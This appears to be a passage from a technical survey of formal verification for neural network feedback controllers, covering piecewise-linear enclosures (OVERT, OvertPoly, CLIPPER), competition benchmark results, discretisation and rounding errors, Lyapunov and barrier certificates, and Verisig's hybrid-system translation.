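The third line is already linear, so only the square, the logarithm and the sine need bounds, and each depends on a single variable. OVERT also reduces products to this form by shifting x and y into a positive range and then writing xy as exp(log x + log y).

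It then encloses each curve between piecewise-linear bounds. Where a curve bends downwards, chords lie below it and tangents lie above it. Where it bends upwards, chords lie above and tangents below. OVERT places the pieces so that the area between the bound and the curve is as small as possible. For sine between 0 and π/2, with two pieces on each side, one can do this by hand:

- The lower bound consists of two chords that meet at a point m on the curve. The area is smallest when the slope of the curve at m equals the slope of the straight line between the two ends, so cos m = 1/(π/2) = 0.637. This gives m = 0.881 and sin m = 0.771. The chords run from (0, 0) to (0.881, 0.771) and on to (1.571, 1).
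- The upper bound consists of the tangents at the two ends, y = x and y = 1, which meet at x = 1.

The enclosure is widest at x = 1, where it allows values from 0.811 to 1, while the true value is 0.841. A third tangent near the middle would reduce the upper bound's largest error from 0.16 to about 0.05.

In the MILP, a variable y replaces sin x. The upper bound needs only the constraints y ≤ x and y ≤ 1. The lower bound also needs a 0-or-1 variable, because a different chord applies on each side of m. The solver may choose any y between the bounds, so the model is an over-approximation. In the pendulum that Sidrane and colleagues use,

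new ω = ω + 0.1·(2·sin θ + 8·u),

so at its widest point this enclosure leaves the new velocity uncertain by 0.038. In their experiments they used enough pieces to keep the relative error of every bound below 2%.

### One MILP for the policy and the enclosed dynamics

The same MILP encodes the policy's ReLUs in the usual way, and each further time step adds another copy of the policy and dynamics constraints. An enclosure needs an input range, so OVERT first computes a box of reachable states for each step and encloses the dynamics over that box. It then joins several steps into one program, which recovers some of the precision that the boxes lose.

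For a pendulum policy with two layers of 25 ReLUs, Sidrane and colleagues proved in 99 seconds that the angle stays above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps. Boxes computed one step at a time were too loose to prove this. The general-purpose solver dReal did not finish the same problem in 12 hours.

Checking directly whether any run violates the property can be much faster than computing the reachable set. In the TORA benchmark, a weight on a rotating arm has to steady a cart on a spring. With a policy of three layers of 100 ReLUs, computing the reachable sets took more than 18 hours, while the direct check took less than 9 minutes. To bound a reachable set with a box, the solver has to find the smallest and largest value of each of the four state variables. For the direct check, it only has to find one run that violates the property or show that there is none.

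### Enclosing products on a grid

The program OvertPoly, which *Polyhedral Enclosures* introduces, handles products differently. In the Unicycle benchmark, a simple car with speed v and heading θ has to drive to a goal, and one of its coordinates changes at the rate v·cos θ. OvertPoly encloses cos θ as OVERT does, and then builds an upper and a lower surface for the product over a grid of speeds and headings:

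1. In each grid cell, it multiplies the range of v by the range of cos θ.
2. At each grid point, it keeps the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound from the cells that meet there.
3. It divides the cells into triangles and interpolates the bounds between their corners.

The second step can give very loose bounds. Suppose two neighbouring cells cover speeds of 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, and cos θ lies between 0.9 and 1 in both. The product v cos θ ranges from 0.9 to 2 in the first cell and from 1.8 to 3 in the second. On the border, where v = 2, the true product lies between 1.8 and 2, but the surfaces allow anything from 0.9 to 3. OvertPoly can use a finer grid, or tighten the bounds with linear inequalities for products like those in the braking car's image model. In a five-step test on Unicycle, the inequalities reduced the volume of the reachable set by 56% and raised the computing time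 from 20 to 24 seconds.

OvertPoly puts the surfaces into the MILP by writing the state as a weighted average of the corners of one triangle, which 0-or-1 variables select. The value of the product must then lie between the same weighted averages of the lower and upper bounds. The program also leaves out constraints that cannot affect the variable it is bounding. In a cruise control benchmark with six state variables, each update depends on only two or three of them, and this pruning cut the time from 186 to 12 seconds.

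OvertPoly is usually faster but less precise than OVERTVerify, the verifier built on OVERT. On Unicycle, it took 3,941 seconds, compared with 16,348 for OVERTVerify, and its final set was about 60% larger. Both differences grew in a test with a rotating rigid body. OVERTVerify took more than three hours once it joined three steps. OvertPoly could join 20 steps in less than three hours, but its sets were then several orders of magnitude larger.

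The policy's exact weights can affect verification time more than its size does. OvertPoly took 562 seconds on the standard TORA policy, but about 2 seconds on a newly trained policy of the same shape and 3 seconds on one with layers twice as wide.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same enclosures to work backwards from a goal or an unsafe region. With disturbances, the two cases need different sets, because a safety proof has to exclude every state that might reach the unsafe region, while a proof of success can count only states that are certain to reach the goal.

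### CLIPPER: enclosures as nodes in the graph

MILP solvers slow down when a policy has many undecided ReLUs, and both programs accept only policies with piecewise-linear activations. Akinwande and colleagues therefore move the enclosures into a bound-propagation verifier, which also handles smooth activations such as tanh. Their program, CLIPPER, works in three stages.

**Two planes for each enclosure.** Bound propagation needs a single linear function below each operation and another above it. CLIPPER chooses a slope and shifts the plane down until it lies on or below the enclosure's lower bound at every grid point. Between grid points the lower bound is an average of its values at the corners, so the plane stays below it there too. The upper plane works the same way. Every slope gives a sound bound, so the program can search freely for slopes that give tight ones. For the sine enclosure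 above, a slope of 0.637 gives

0.637x ≤ sin x ≤ 0.637x + 0.363.

This band is 0.363 wide everywhere, while the original enclosure was at most 0.19 wide.

A single computation graph covers all time steps. For each step, it contains a copy of the policy, a node for each nonlinear term in the dynamics, and a linear layer that combines them into the next state. Bounds propagated through the whole graph account for how actions depend on states and how later states depend on earlier ones.

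**Branching on neurons and enclosures.** If the final bound is too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem in two. It can split the input range of a neuron in the policy, or the range of a state variable at any time step. After a split of the second kind, each half gets its own planes. Splitting the sine example at x = 1 gives

- 0.811x ≤ sin x ≤ x on the left,
- 0.811 + 0.332·(x − 1) ≤ sin x ≤ 1 on the right,

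and both bands are again at most 0.19 wide. To choose a split, the program estimates from gradients how much each one would improve the final bound. If it splits the state at step 10, each half covers only the runs that pass through it at that step, and the program recomputes the later ranges for each half. Every run passes through at least one half, so two successful proofs cover them all.

The planes enclose a whole term such as v·cos θ at once. The alternative is to bound the cosine and the product separately and let the verifier combine the bounds. Akinwande and colleagues compared the two methods on Unicycle after 15 steps, without splitting. Separate bounds gave a reachable set 3.3 times smaller but took 88 seconds instead of 12. CLIPPER therefore starts with the planes' looser bounds and uses the time saved for splitting.

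A second test compared splitting at any step with splitting only the initial states, using 96 pieces in each case. Splitting at any step gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller but took 15% to 25% longer.

The choice between neurons and enclosures has been tested less. On the competition problems described next, CLIPPER never split a neuron, because the enclosures caused most of the looseness. Only seven of the Unicycle policy's 500 ReLUs were undecided in the first pass.

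### Twelve problems from the 2025 competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for programs that verify closed loops. For 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five programs and 12 benchmarks for neural network policies. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists four programs for 2026.

Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER and five other programs on 12 problems from the 2025 benchmarks, covering nine systems. They ran all the programs themselves, so their results are not the official ones. CLIPPER solved ten problems, CORA eight, immrax seven, and OvertPoly, OVERTVerify and CROWN-Reach four each.

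Four of the 12 properties appear to be false, and a program counted as having "solved" those if it computed a reachable set. For the other eight, the table shows how many seconds each program took to find a proof. A dash means the program found no proof, and "n/s" means it does not support the problem.

| Problem | State variables | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CROWN-Reach |
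|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 111 | – |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562 | 984 | – |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | 3,941 | 16,348 | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | n/s | n/s | 2.4 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 865 | 265 | – | n/s | n/s | – |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 106 | 7.4 | – | n/s | n/s | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | – | – | – | n/s | n/s | – |
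| Quadrotor | 12 | – | – | – | n/s | n/s | – |

If only proofs are counted, CLIPPER leads CORA six to five. Its advantage over the MILP programs is much larger. It was about 50 times as fast as OvertPoly on Unicycle and about 800 times as fast on TORA 1.

CORA was faster on Unicycle and both navigation problems. It also computed the smallest final set on six of the 12 problems, including TORA 1 and Unicycle, while CLIPPER did on two. Akinwande and colleagues attribute the difference in set size mainly to CLIPPER storing its reachable sets as boxes. A square turned by 45 degrees needs a box 1.41 times as wide. If a square set makes a full turn in eight such steps, and the program draws a new box after each, the last box is 16 times as wide as the original square, although the set has not grown. CORA uses more flexible shapes that can turn with the set.

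The two navigation problems differ only in the policy. The second policy was trained to be robust to small changes in its input. CLIPPER took an eighth as long on it as on the first, and CORA took about a thirty-sixth as long.

Results for rival programs also depend on their settings. *Polyhedral Enclosures* reported that CORA failed on both TORA and Unicycle, and cited the failures as evidence that CORA has low precision. Akinwande and colleagues found that CORA proves both in seconds with settings from its own competition scripts.

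No program solved the docking or quadrotor problems. The docking dynamics are linear, so nonlinear dynamics cannot be the obstacle in that problem. Its policy has 512 tanh units, and the property leaves little room for error. The spacecraft's speed must not exceed 0.2 plus 0.002054 times its distance from the target. In the worst permitted starting state, the limit is 0.403 and the speed is 0.396. The reachable set has to stay within that margin at the start and then satisfy a changing limit for 40 steps. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its altitude has to reach a band only 0.12 wide from a starting range 0.8 wide.

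### The discretised system and the real one

Real machines move continuously, and the competition describes its benchmarks with differential equations. OVERT, OvertPoly and CLIPPER need a rule for the next state instead. Akinwande and colleagues obtain one with the forward Euler method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step of length δ:

new state = state + δ·(rate of change at the start of the step).

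A proof then applies to this rule and not directly to the machine. Sidrane and colleagues don't compare OVERT with continuous-time programs because they consider the two kinds of system too different.

TORA shows how large the difference can be. Ignore the rotating arm, and let p be the cart's position and q its velocity. The spring gives p′ = q and q′ = −p, so p² + q² stays constant and the cart swings equally far each time. For the Euler version,

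(p + δq)² + (q − δp)² = (1 + δ²)·(p² + q²),

so the swing grows at every step. With δ = 0.1 it grows by 10% in 20 steps. With δ = 0.5 it triples in ten.

Two of the TORA problems require the cart to reach a goal region within five seconds. Akinwande and colleagues use δ = 0.5 for these problems and classify both properties as false. This δ adds so much artificial growth that the result is hardly evidence that the real cart misses the goal.

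The paper gives δ = 1 for TORA 1, which cannot be right if the proof is correct. The property requires the cart to stay between −2 and 2. With δ = 1, the Euler version takes the cart below −2 after three steps from every permitted start, because the arm can change the cart's velocity by at most 0.1 per step. The proof probably used δ = 0.1, the value in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, since the two papers report matching times for OvertPoly and OVERTVerify. Twenty steps would then cover only two of the twenty seconds required by the competition.

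A bound on the Euler error would extend the proof to the real motion. By Taylor's theorem, the error in one step is at most δ²/2 times the largest second derivative. While TORA stays inside its permitted box, the cart's acceleration is at most 2.1, so with δ = 0.1 its position is off by at most 0.0105 per step. CLIPPER already allows a bounded disturbance at each step, so one could include this error and similar ones for the other variables in that disturbance. The proof would then cover the real states at the sampling times. Covering the motion between those times requires a further margin of 0.1, because a cart moving at speed 2 can get that far from its nearest sampled position.

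Continuous-time programs avoid the Euler error. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, for example, enclose the motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials with a bound on the error. But they still have to model the policy's timing correctly. Most of the 2025 programs modeled the policy as holding each action until its next update, while immrax modeled it as updating continuously. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that these two approaches led to different results on the pendulum and attitude control benchmarks.

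### Rounding errors in the verifier

Rounding can make a verifier's bounds slightly wrong. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + 0.00000001 rounds to 1. If every state above 1 is unsafe, an upper bound that should lie just above 1 can round to exactly 1, and the verifier would then declare an unsafe system safe.

Sidrane and colleagues ran another verifier, NNV, on the pendulum and saw what may be a much larger numerical failure. Its sets grew to about a million wide. From step 21 on, they no longer contained the true states, and by step 24 they had collapsed to lines. Sidrane and colleagues suspect numerical errors, but they had adapted NNV to discrete time themselves, so the adaptation could be at fault. NNV failed to prove the property, so no false proof resulted, but a set that doesn't contain the true states could easily miss an unsafe region that the system reaches.

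OVERT has two safeguards. It raises every upper bound and lowers every lower bound by a small amount, which is 0.01 in the pendulum example and far larger than ordinary rounding errors. It also uses the more conservative of the two values that a MILP solver reports. When minimizing an angle, the solver reports the smallest angle it has found and a limit that no solution can go below. OVERT uses the limit, so stopping the search early does not make the set too small. But the solver computes that limit in floating-point arithmetic too, which leaves a small gap in the guarantee.

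Interval arithmetic can close such gaps by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the result always contains the exact value. JuliaReach uses interval arithmetic for the dynamics. Alternatively, the verifier can produce a certificate that a separate program checks with exact fractions, as *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* proposes for networks alone. Such certificates could also suit OVERT and OvertPoly, whose programs likewise consist of linear constraints and 0-or-1 variables, but the checker would also have to confirm that the straight lines enclose the sine.

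## Stability proofs: dynamics, controller and certificate in one graph

The proofs in the previous section cover a fixed number of steps, and covering more steps requires a larger query. A stability proof covers all future time with a query about a single step. It shows that the closed loop settles at an equilibrium, a state that the loop maps to itself, such as an upright pendulum at rest.

The method dates from 1892 and is named after Aleksandr Lyapunov. One looks for a function V that behaves like an energy. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Writing x′ for the next state, the decrease condition is

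V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x),

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V loses at least a tenth of its value per step, so less than 1% remains after 44 steps. The verifier never follows a run. It checks every state together with its successor, and applying the inequality again and again covers the rest of time.

Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, calls such a function a certificate and notes that computer scientists use the same idea to prove that programs terminate. If a quantity falls on every pass through a loop and cannot fall forever, the loop must end.

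### Why one step is enough

A verifier checks the decrease condition only on a box B, and a run might leave that box. Suppose B is the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates, V is the sum of the squared coordinates, and each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the centre and moves it 10% closer to the centre. V falls by 19% per step, but the corner (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.27), which is outside B, where the verifier hasn't checked the condition.

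A run that starts in the disc where V is below 1 cannot leave it, because V falls at every step. The disc is therefore an invariant, like the sets in the pole-balancing proofs, and the condition applies at every later step too. A sublevel set is the set of states where V is below some value ρ. If a sublevel set lies inside the checked box, every run that starts in it converges to the equilibrium, so it is part of the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the loop converges.

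The smallest example has one state variable, with x′ = 0.5x and V(x) = |x|. Two ReLUs express V, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For κ = 0.1, the verifier has to show that

V(x′) − 0.9·V(x) = ReLU(0.5x) + ReLU(−0.5x) − 0.9·ReLU(x) − 0.9·ReLU(−x)

is never positive. For x ≥ 0, this equals 0.5x − 0.9x = −0.4x. For x < 0, it equals −0.5x + 0.9x = 0.4x. Both are at most 0, so the condition holds. A MILP solver finds the maximum of 0 directly. One pass of bound propagation over [−1, 1] gives an upper bound of 0.5 at best, but splitting the range at zero completes the proof.

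### Training against a mixed-integer solver

In a real system, the graph contains the policy, the dynamics and two copies of V, one applied to x and one to x′. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) encode the whole graph as a MILP in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*. They first train a network to imitate the dynamics. The policy and V are also networks, and all three use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The decrease condition is therefore piecewise linear in x, so the MILP represents it exactly.

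For an equilibrium x*, their certificate has the form

V(x) = N(x) − N(x*) + |R(x − x*)|,

where N is a network, R is a matrix and the bars stand for the sum of absolute values. This makes V zero at the equilibrium. Without the last term, V would usually be linear near x* and therefore negative on one side of it.

Dai and colleagues train the policy and V together, alternating between training and checking as in *Neural Abstractions*. The solver finds the states that most violate positivity or the decrease condition, and these states join the training set. The loop ends when the solver proves that no violation remains.

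A second version keeps no training set and uses gradient descent to directly reduce the largest violation the solver finds. The table gives average combined times for training and proof, on fairly small boxes. A quadrotor is a drone with four propellers, and the 2D version moves in a vertical plane.

| System | State variables | With stored counterexamples | Reducing the largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
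| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | unfinished after 5 days | 66 h |

Dai and colleagues suspect that in 12 dimensions the first version fits the stored states while creating new violations elsewhere, but they call the comparison inconclusive. Larger boxes took up to 3 hours for the pendulum and a day for the 2D quadrotor.

In 10,000 simulations of the 2D quadrotor, the learned policy reached a stable hover 9,996 times, compared with 8,078 for a standard linear controller. The linear controller often commanded more thrust than the motors could deliver.

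### Bound propagation and a less restrictive query

In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), Yang, Dai and colleagues replaced the MILP solver with alpha-beta-CROWN. Its bound propagation handles sines and products, so the graph can contain the equations of motion instead of a network trained to imitate them. They also constructed V to be positive away from the equilibrium for any weights, which leaves only the decrease condition to check.

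They changed the query as well. Earlier methods required V to decrease everywhere in the box B and then looked for the largest sublevel set inside it. Yang and colleagues require that every x in B satisfies at least one of these conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ,
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and x′ lies in B.

The first condition exempts states outside the sublevel set, which the proof does not cover. The second keeps the next state in the box, so the certified region can extend to the box's sides. Suppose each step moves the state 10% closer to the centre, and V is again the sum of squares. The new query certifies the whole box, whereas the largest sublevel set that fits inside the box covers 79% of it in two dimensions and only 8% in six.

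On the 2D quadrotor, this change decided whether training could succeed. With the old condition, Yang and colleagues always found counterexamples during training.

They find counterexamples with a gradient search that takes little compute, and run the verifier only after training, to find the largest ρ it can prove. To compare verifiers, they checked existing policies from a 2023 paper by Wu and colleagues, which used a MILP solver. Bound propagation cut the time for a cart-pole from 448 to 129 seconds. On the pendulum it took 11.3 seconds instead of 7.8, mostly because of the program's start-up time.

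### Adding a state estimator

A policy that cannot measure the full state needs an estimate of it. Yang and colleagues add a third network, the estimator, which updates its estimate s at each step:

new s = f(s, u) + N(s, y − h(s)) − N(s, 0).

Here f is the dynamics, u is the action, y is the sensor reading, and h(s) is the reading expected if the estimate were correct. If the estimate is correct, the two network terms cancel and the estimate stays correct.

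The graph then contains the sensor formula, the estimator, the policy, two copies of the dynamics and two copies of V. The verifier's input is the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of dimensions. A proof shows that both the state and the error converge.

One test uses a quadrotor that must hold its height using lidar. Each beam measures height divided by the cosine of the beam's angle to the vertical, limited to between 0 and 5 metres. The query has eight inputs, four state variables and four estimation errors, and took 8.9 hours to verify. Yang and colleagues report that these are the first formal stability proofs for neural policies with such estimators. But the model has no sensor noise, and the only uncertainty is in the initial state and estimate.

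### Training on the verifier's bounds

Training on counterexamples removes violations at individual states but does not tighten the bounds over whole regions. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore train on boxes of states. Bound propagation gives a proven upper limit on the violation in each box, and gradient descent can reduce that limit because it is a differentiable function of the weights. Training splits boxes that remain unproved in two, and the verifier later starts from the resulting boxes.

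The table compares this method with that of Yang and colleagues. "Region" is the volume of the certified region, estimated on a grid. The last column shows how many boxes the verifier examined for the policies of Shi and colleagues.

| System | Inputs | Time, Yang | Region, Yang | Time, Shi | Region, Shi | Boxes examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 239 | 1.8 s | 505 | 12 |
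| Path tracking | 2 | 39 s | 18.3 | 3.0 s | 20.8 | 60,079 |
| Pendulum, angle sensor | 4 | 94 s | 6.3 | 5.3 s | 12.2 | 134,187 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | – | 2.7 s | 1.35 | 17,940 |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | – | – | 16 s | 47 | 41 million |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 3.3 | 49 s | 54 | 154 million |
| 2D quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 billion |

Volumes in many dimensions can be misleading. The last region has 164 times the volume of its predecessor, but stretching the predecessor by a factor of about 1.9 in each of the eight dimensions would produce the same increase. The last region still fills only about 0.1% of the box that the verifier checks, while the pendulum's region fills 88% of its box.

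Longer training offsets part of the time saved in verification. For the lidar quadrotor, training time rose from 7.5 minutes to 2 hours, but the total fell from 9 hours to 2.8. For the quadrotor with a known state, the total rose from 1.2 to 1.5 hours. Without the handover of boxes, the lidar proof did not finish within 12 hours.

### Barrier functions and continuous time

The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues describes one method for all of this. The user writes the dynamics, policy and certificate as a computation graph and states a condition on its output. Proving a different property usually requires changing only a few lines of code.

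One such property is safety without convergence. A barrier function h is at least 0 on a chosen safe set and negative outside it. In continuous time, the condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some positive α. The closer the state comes to the edge of the set, the more slowly h may fall. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all, so no run can cross.

The rate of change of h depends on its gradient, so the verifier extends the graph with nodes that compute derivatives by the chain rule. It can also check a barrier before anyone has chosen a policy, by showing that there is always a permitted action that satisfies the condition. If the dynamics are linear in the action and the permitted actions form a polytope, a best action lies at one of its corners, so the graph only has to take the maximum over the corners.

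Lyapunov functions for continuous time need the same derivative nodes. They also need a check that, wherever the sublevel set touches a side of the box, the motion does not point outwards.

### Certificates in the neural network competition

The annual verification competition VNN-COMP includes control certificates among its test problems. Sasaki and colleagues describe its problems as open-loop, in contrast to the closed-loop problems of ARCH-COMP. Stability queries have features of both, because each query covers one evaluation of the graph, as an open-loop query does, but its proof applies to the closed loop for all time.

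Ladner and colleagues list two sets of this kind for 2026:

| | lsnc_relu | cersyve |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Lyapunov stability | neural certificates for control |
| Networks | 1 | 12 |
| Parameters per network | 275 | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| Inputs | 6 | 2 to 6 |
| Queries | 80 | 12 |
| Average time limit | about 27 s | about 90 s |
| Tools entered, of 13 | 8 | 11 |

Both sets counted towards the main track, which alpha-beta-CROWN won. That track grew from 12 sets of problems in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*) to 16 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 24 in 2026.

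The competition's original query language could not express a property that applies the same network twice, as the decrease condition does with V, so both copies had to be part of a single network. A version introduced in 2026 allows several networks and nonlinear arithmetic in one query. One of the first sets to require it, on nonlinear adaptive cruise control, has 50 queries in the secondary track.

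### The neighbourhood of the equilibrium

At the equilibrium, V(x) and V(x′) are both zero, so the decrease condition holds with equality and even a slightly loose bound makes the proof fail. In the scalar example, if a piece of the range runs from −a to b, with zero inside it, bound propagation gives an upper bound of at least ab/(a + b), which is positive however small the piece is. Splitting the piece helps only if the cut is exactly at zero. Yang and colleagues changed the verifier to favour cuts through the equilibrium.

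Another remedy is to tolerate a small violation. One code example from Li and colleagues uses κ = 0.1 and allows a violation of up to 0.000001. The resulting condition, V(x′) ≤ 0.9·V(x) + 0.000001, guarantees only that V eventually falls to about 0.00001.

One can also leave out a small region around the equilibrium. In continuous time, Li and colleagues leave out the set where V is below a small value c, and prove that every run enters this set in finite time and stays there. For most purposes this is as good as convergence, for example when a drone only needs to hover within a millimetre of its target.

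Excluding the wrong region can invalidate a proof. Wu and colleagues meant to exclude only the states where every coordinate is between −0.1 and 0.1. Yang and colleagues found that the code for the vertical take-off aircraft excluded every state where at least one coordinate is in that range. In a six-dimensional box from −1 to 1, this skips 47% of the volume instead of the intended millionth. Every run that converges must end in the skipped region. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, training no longer succeeded on that system.

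### Finding V

A counterexample to the decrease condition shows that V is not a valid certificate, but the policy may still be stable. Suppose the state is (p, q) and the next state is (2q, 0). Every run reaches zero within two steps, but V = |p| + |q| doubles on the way from (0, 1) to (2, 0). V = |p| + 4|q| works because its value after one step is 2|q|, which is at most 0.9(|p| + 4|q|).

Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find a Lyapunov function. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020) gives a search method, based on mixed-integer programming, that finds one in a finite number of steps if the set of valid functions meets a certain condition. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* instead compares the learned policy with one that is slower to compute but already known to be stable. If the largest difference between their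 actions is small enough, the learned policy is stable too.

For some systems, no suitable pair of policy and V exists. Dai and colleagues give the example of a unicycle, which cannot move sideways. No policy whose actions vary continuously with the state can bring it to rest at a chosen point from every nearby position, so their method must fail on the unicycle.

### More dimensions and inexact dynamics

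The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each dimension into ten parts gives 100 boxes for a pendulum, a million for a 2D quadrotor and a trillion for a 3D one. Adaptive splitting needs fewer boxes than a uniform grid, but the lidar quadrotor still needed 2.7 billion. Its policy has only two layers of eight neurons. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on values inside the networks as well as on the inputs.

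In 2021, Dai and colleagues proved stability for a 3D quadrotor with 12 state variables, but only under dynamics learned by a neural network. The network had a mean squared error of about 0.0001, and a more accurate one would have been too large for the solver. In simulations with the true equations, V sometimes rose. The quadrotor still always reached its target, but the proof does not cover this.

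The scalar example shows how much of a proof still holds under such an error. Let x′ = 0.5x + d, where d can take any value with |d| ≤ 0.01. Then V(x′) is at most 0.5|x| + 0.01, which is below 0.9|x| only if |x| is above 0.025. Every run still approaches the range from −0.025 to 0.025 and stays there once inside, but it may never settle at zero.

Li and colleagues include such disturbances in the query by adding d as an input. If V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + v for every permitted disturbance, and v is at most κρ, then V never rises above ρ in a run that starts with V below ρ. The verifier still has to confirm that the next state stays in the box. A proven bound on the error of learned dynamics or of discretisation could be added to the query in the same way. Even the proofs that use the equations of motion need a bound on discretisation error, because Yang, Shi and their colleagues advance their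 systems in steps of 0.01 or 0.05 seconds.

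## Translating the policy instead, or checking the two parts separately

The composed models described so far leave the policy as it is and translate the environment into a network, a set of constraints or a computation graph. Another approach is to translate the policy into the language that engineers already use for physics. A third is to leave each part in its own language, check the two with different tools, and prove that the results fit together.

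### A neural network as a differential equation

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, translate the policy into a hybrid system. They object to approximating the physics with a ReLU network, as NSVerify does for the pendulum, because it is unclear what a proof about the approximation means for the real system. A hybrid system has several modes, each with its own differential equations, and jumps between modes that can reset variables. Engineers use hybrid systems to describe machines that move continuously but switch behaviour, and programs such as Flow* compute the reachable sets of these systems.

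The translation works for networks built from the sigmoid, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose slope satisfies s′ = s·(1 − s). To compute s(z) for a neuron with input z, let a variable g start at 0.5 and follow

g′ = z·g·(1 − g)

for one unit of time. The solution is g(t) = s(z·t), so g ends at s(z). For example, one neuron in the paper computes s(0.3x + 0.2y + 0.1), where x lies between 2 and 3 and y between 1 and 2. Its input z lies between 0.9 and 1.4, so after one unit of time g lies between 0.711 and 0.802, which is exactly the neuron's range.

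All neurons in a layer run together in one mode. When the clock reaches 1, the system jumps to the mode for the next layer, computes the new inputs from the final values of g, and resets each g to 0.5 and the clock to 0. A network with L layers of N neurons becomes a hybrid system with L + 1 modes and 2N variables, plus the clock and the output. Time in these modes is fictitious, so the physical variables stay fixed until the network finishes.

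The encoding is exact, and a similar equation covers tanh. The analysis is approximate because Flow* encloses the reachable sets in Taylor models, whose error terms can grow from layer to layer and from step to step. The method does not apply to ReLU networks.

Ivanov and colleagues tested it on two systems. In the first, a weak car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed for the opposite one. The car scores 100 for reaching the top, minus a penalty for effort, and the usual standard is an average score of 90 over 100 attempts. They tried to prove that a policy with two layers of 16 neurons scores at least 90 from every permitted start. They divided the starting positions into 13 intervals and succeeded on 12, in about three hours altogether. In the remaining interval, they found a start from which the car scores only 88.

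In the second test, a quadrotor has to stay within 0.32 metres of a planned path for 30 steps. Its policy has two layers of 20 neurons and picks one of eight actions, so Flow* had to follow every sequence of actions the policy might choose. Proving the property for a starting square 10 centimetres wide took 7.5 hours.

They also compared how Verisig and a MILP scale when analyzing the network alone. The MILP replaces each sigmoid with about 100 straight pieces. It was faster for small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly, up to ten layers of 128 neurons.

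### The racing car

The lidar-steered racing car in *Case Study* was a much harder test for Verisig. The car drives along a corridor and around a right-angled corner for 7 seconds, steering ten times a second, and must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls. If a lidar beam could hit either of two walls from somewhere in the reachable set, Flow* has to follow both cases.

| Lidar beams | Policies tested | Policies proved safe |
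|---|---|---|
| 21 | 12 | 7 |
| 41 | 2 | 1, except for 2 of 100 starting intervals |
| 61 | 2 | 0 |

A full scan has 1,081 beams. With 41 beams, checking each 2-millimetre starting interval took 3.3 hours on average. The largest policy with a proof had two layers of 128 neurons and used 21 beams. Analyzing the network took only about a tenth of the total time, so the sensor and the car's motion were the main obstacle, even with the policy written in the same formalism.

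The researchers then drove all twelve 21-beam policies in a real corridor, ten times each. The corridor had shiny surfaces, which deflect lidar beams and can make a wall seem to be missing. With most of these surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe, compared with 76 when they were uncovered. In the uncovered corridor, one policy crashed in all ten runs even though it had been proved safe on the assumption that the lidar never fails, while a policy without a proof was safe in eight.

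Later versions of Verisig gradually dropped the differential equation. *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) approximates the sigmoid with a Taylor series and bounds the error. In *Verisig 2.0*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues pass Taylor models directly through the neurons. When the error term becomes too large, they replace the set with a slightly larger one that has no error term, which slows the growth of errors in later steps. On a 21-beam racing problem, this cut the time from 52,021 to 3,654 seconds on one processor core. Using 40 cores saved only another 243 seconds. The largest networks they tested had two layers of 200 neurons or three layers of 100.

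*Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that, instead of using a network, choose each action by running a few steps of gradient descent on a cost function. Each descent step becomes a mode of the hybrid system. Computing the reachable sets for five seconds of motion took 4,237 seconds for a quadrotor and 19,570 seconds for a pole on a cart. The starting positions covered only 0.02 millimetres in each direction for the quadrotor and 0.1 millimetres for the cart.

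### Linking two verifiers with a bridge

Using a separate tool for each part avoids the translation. However, *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* describes how converting sets between the tools' formats loses dependencies in every control cycle.

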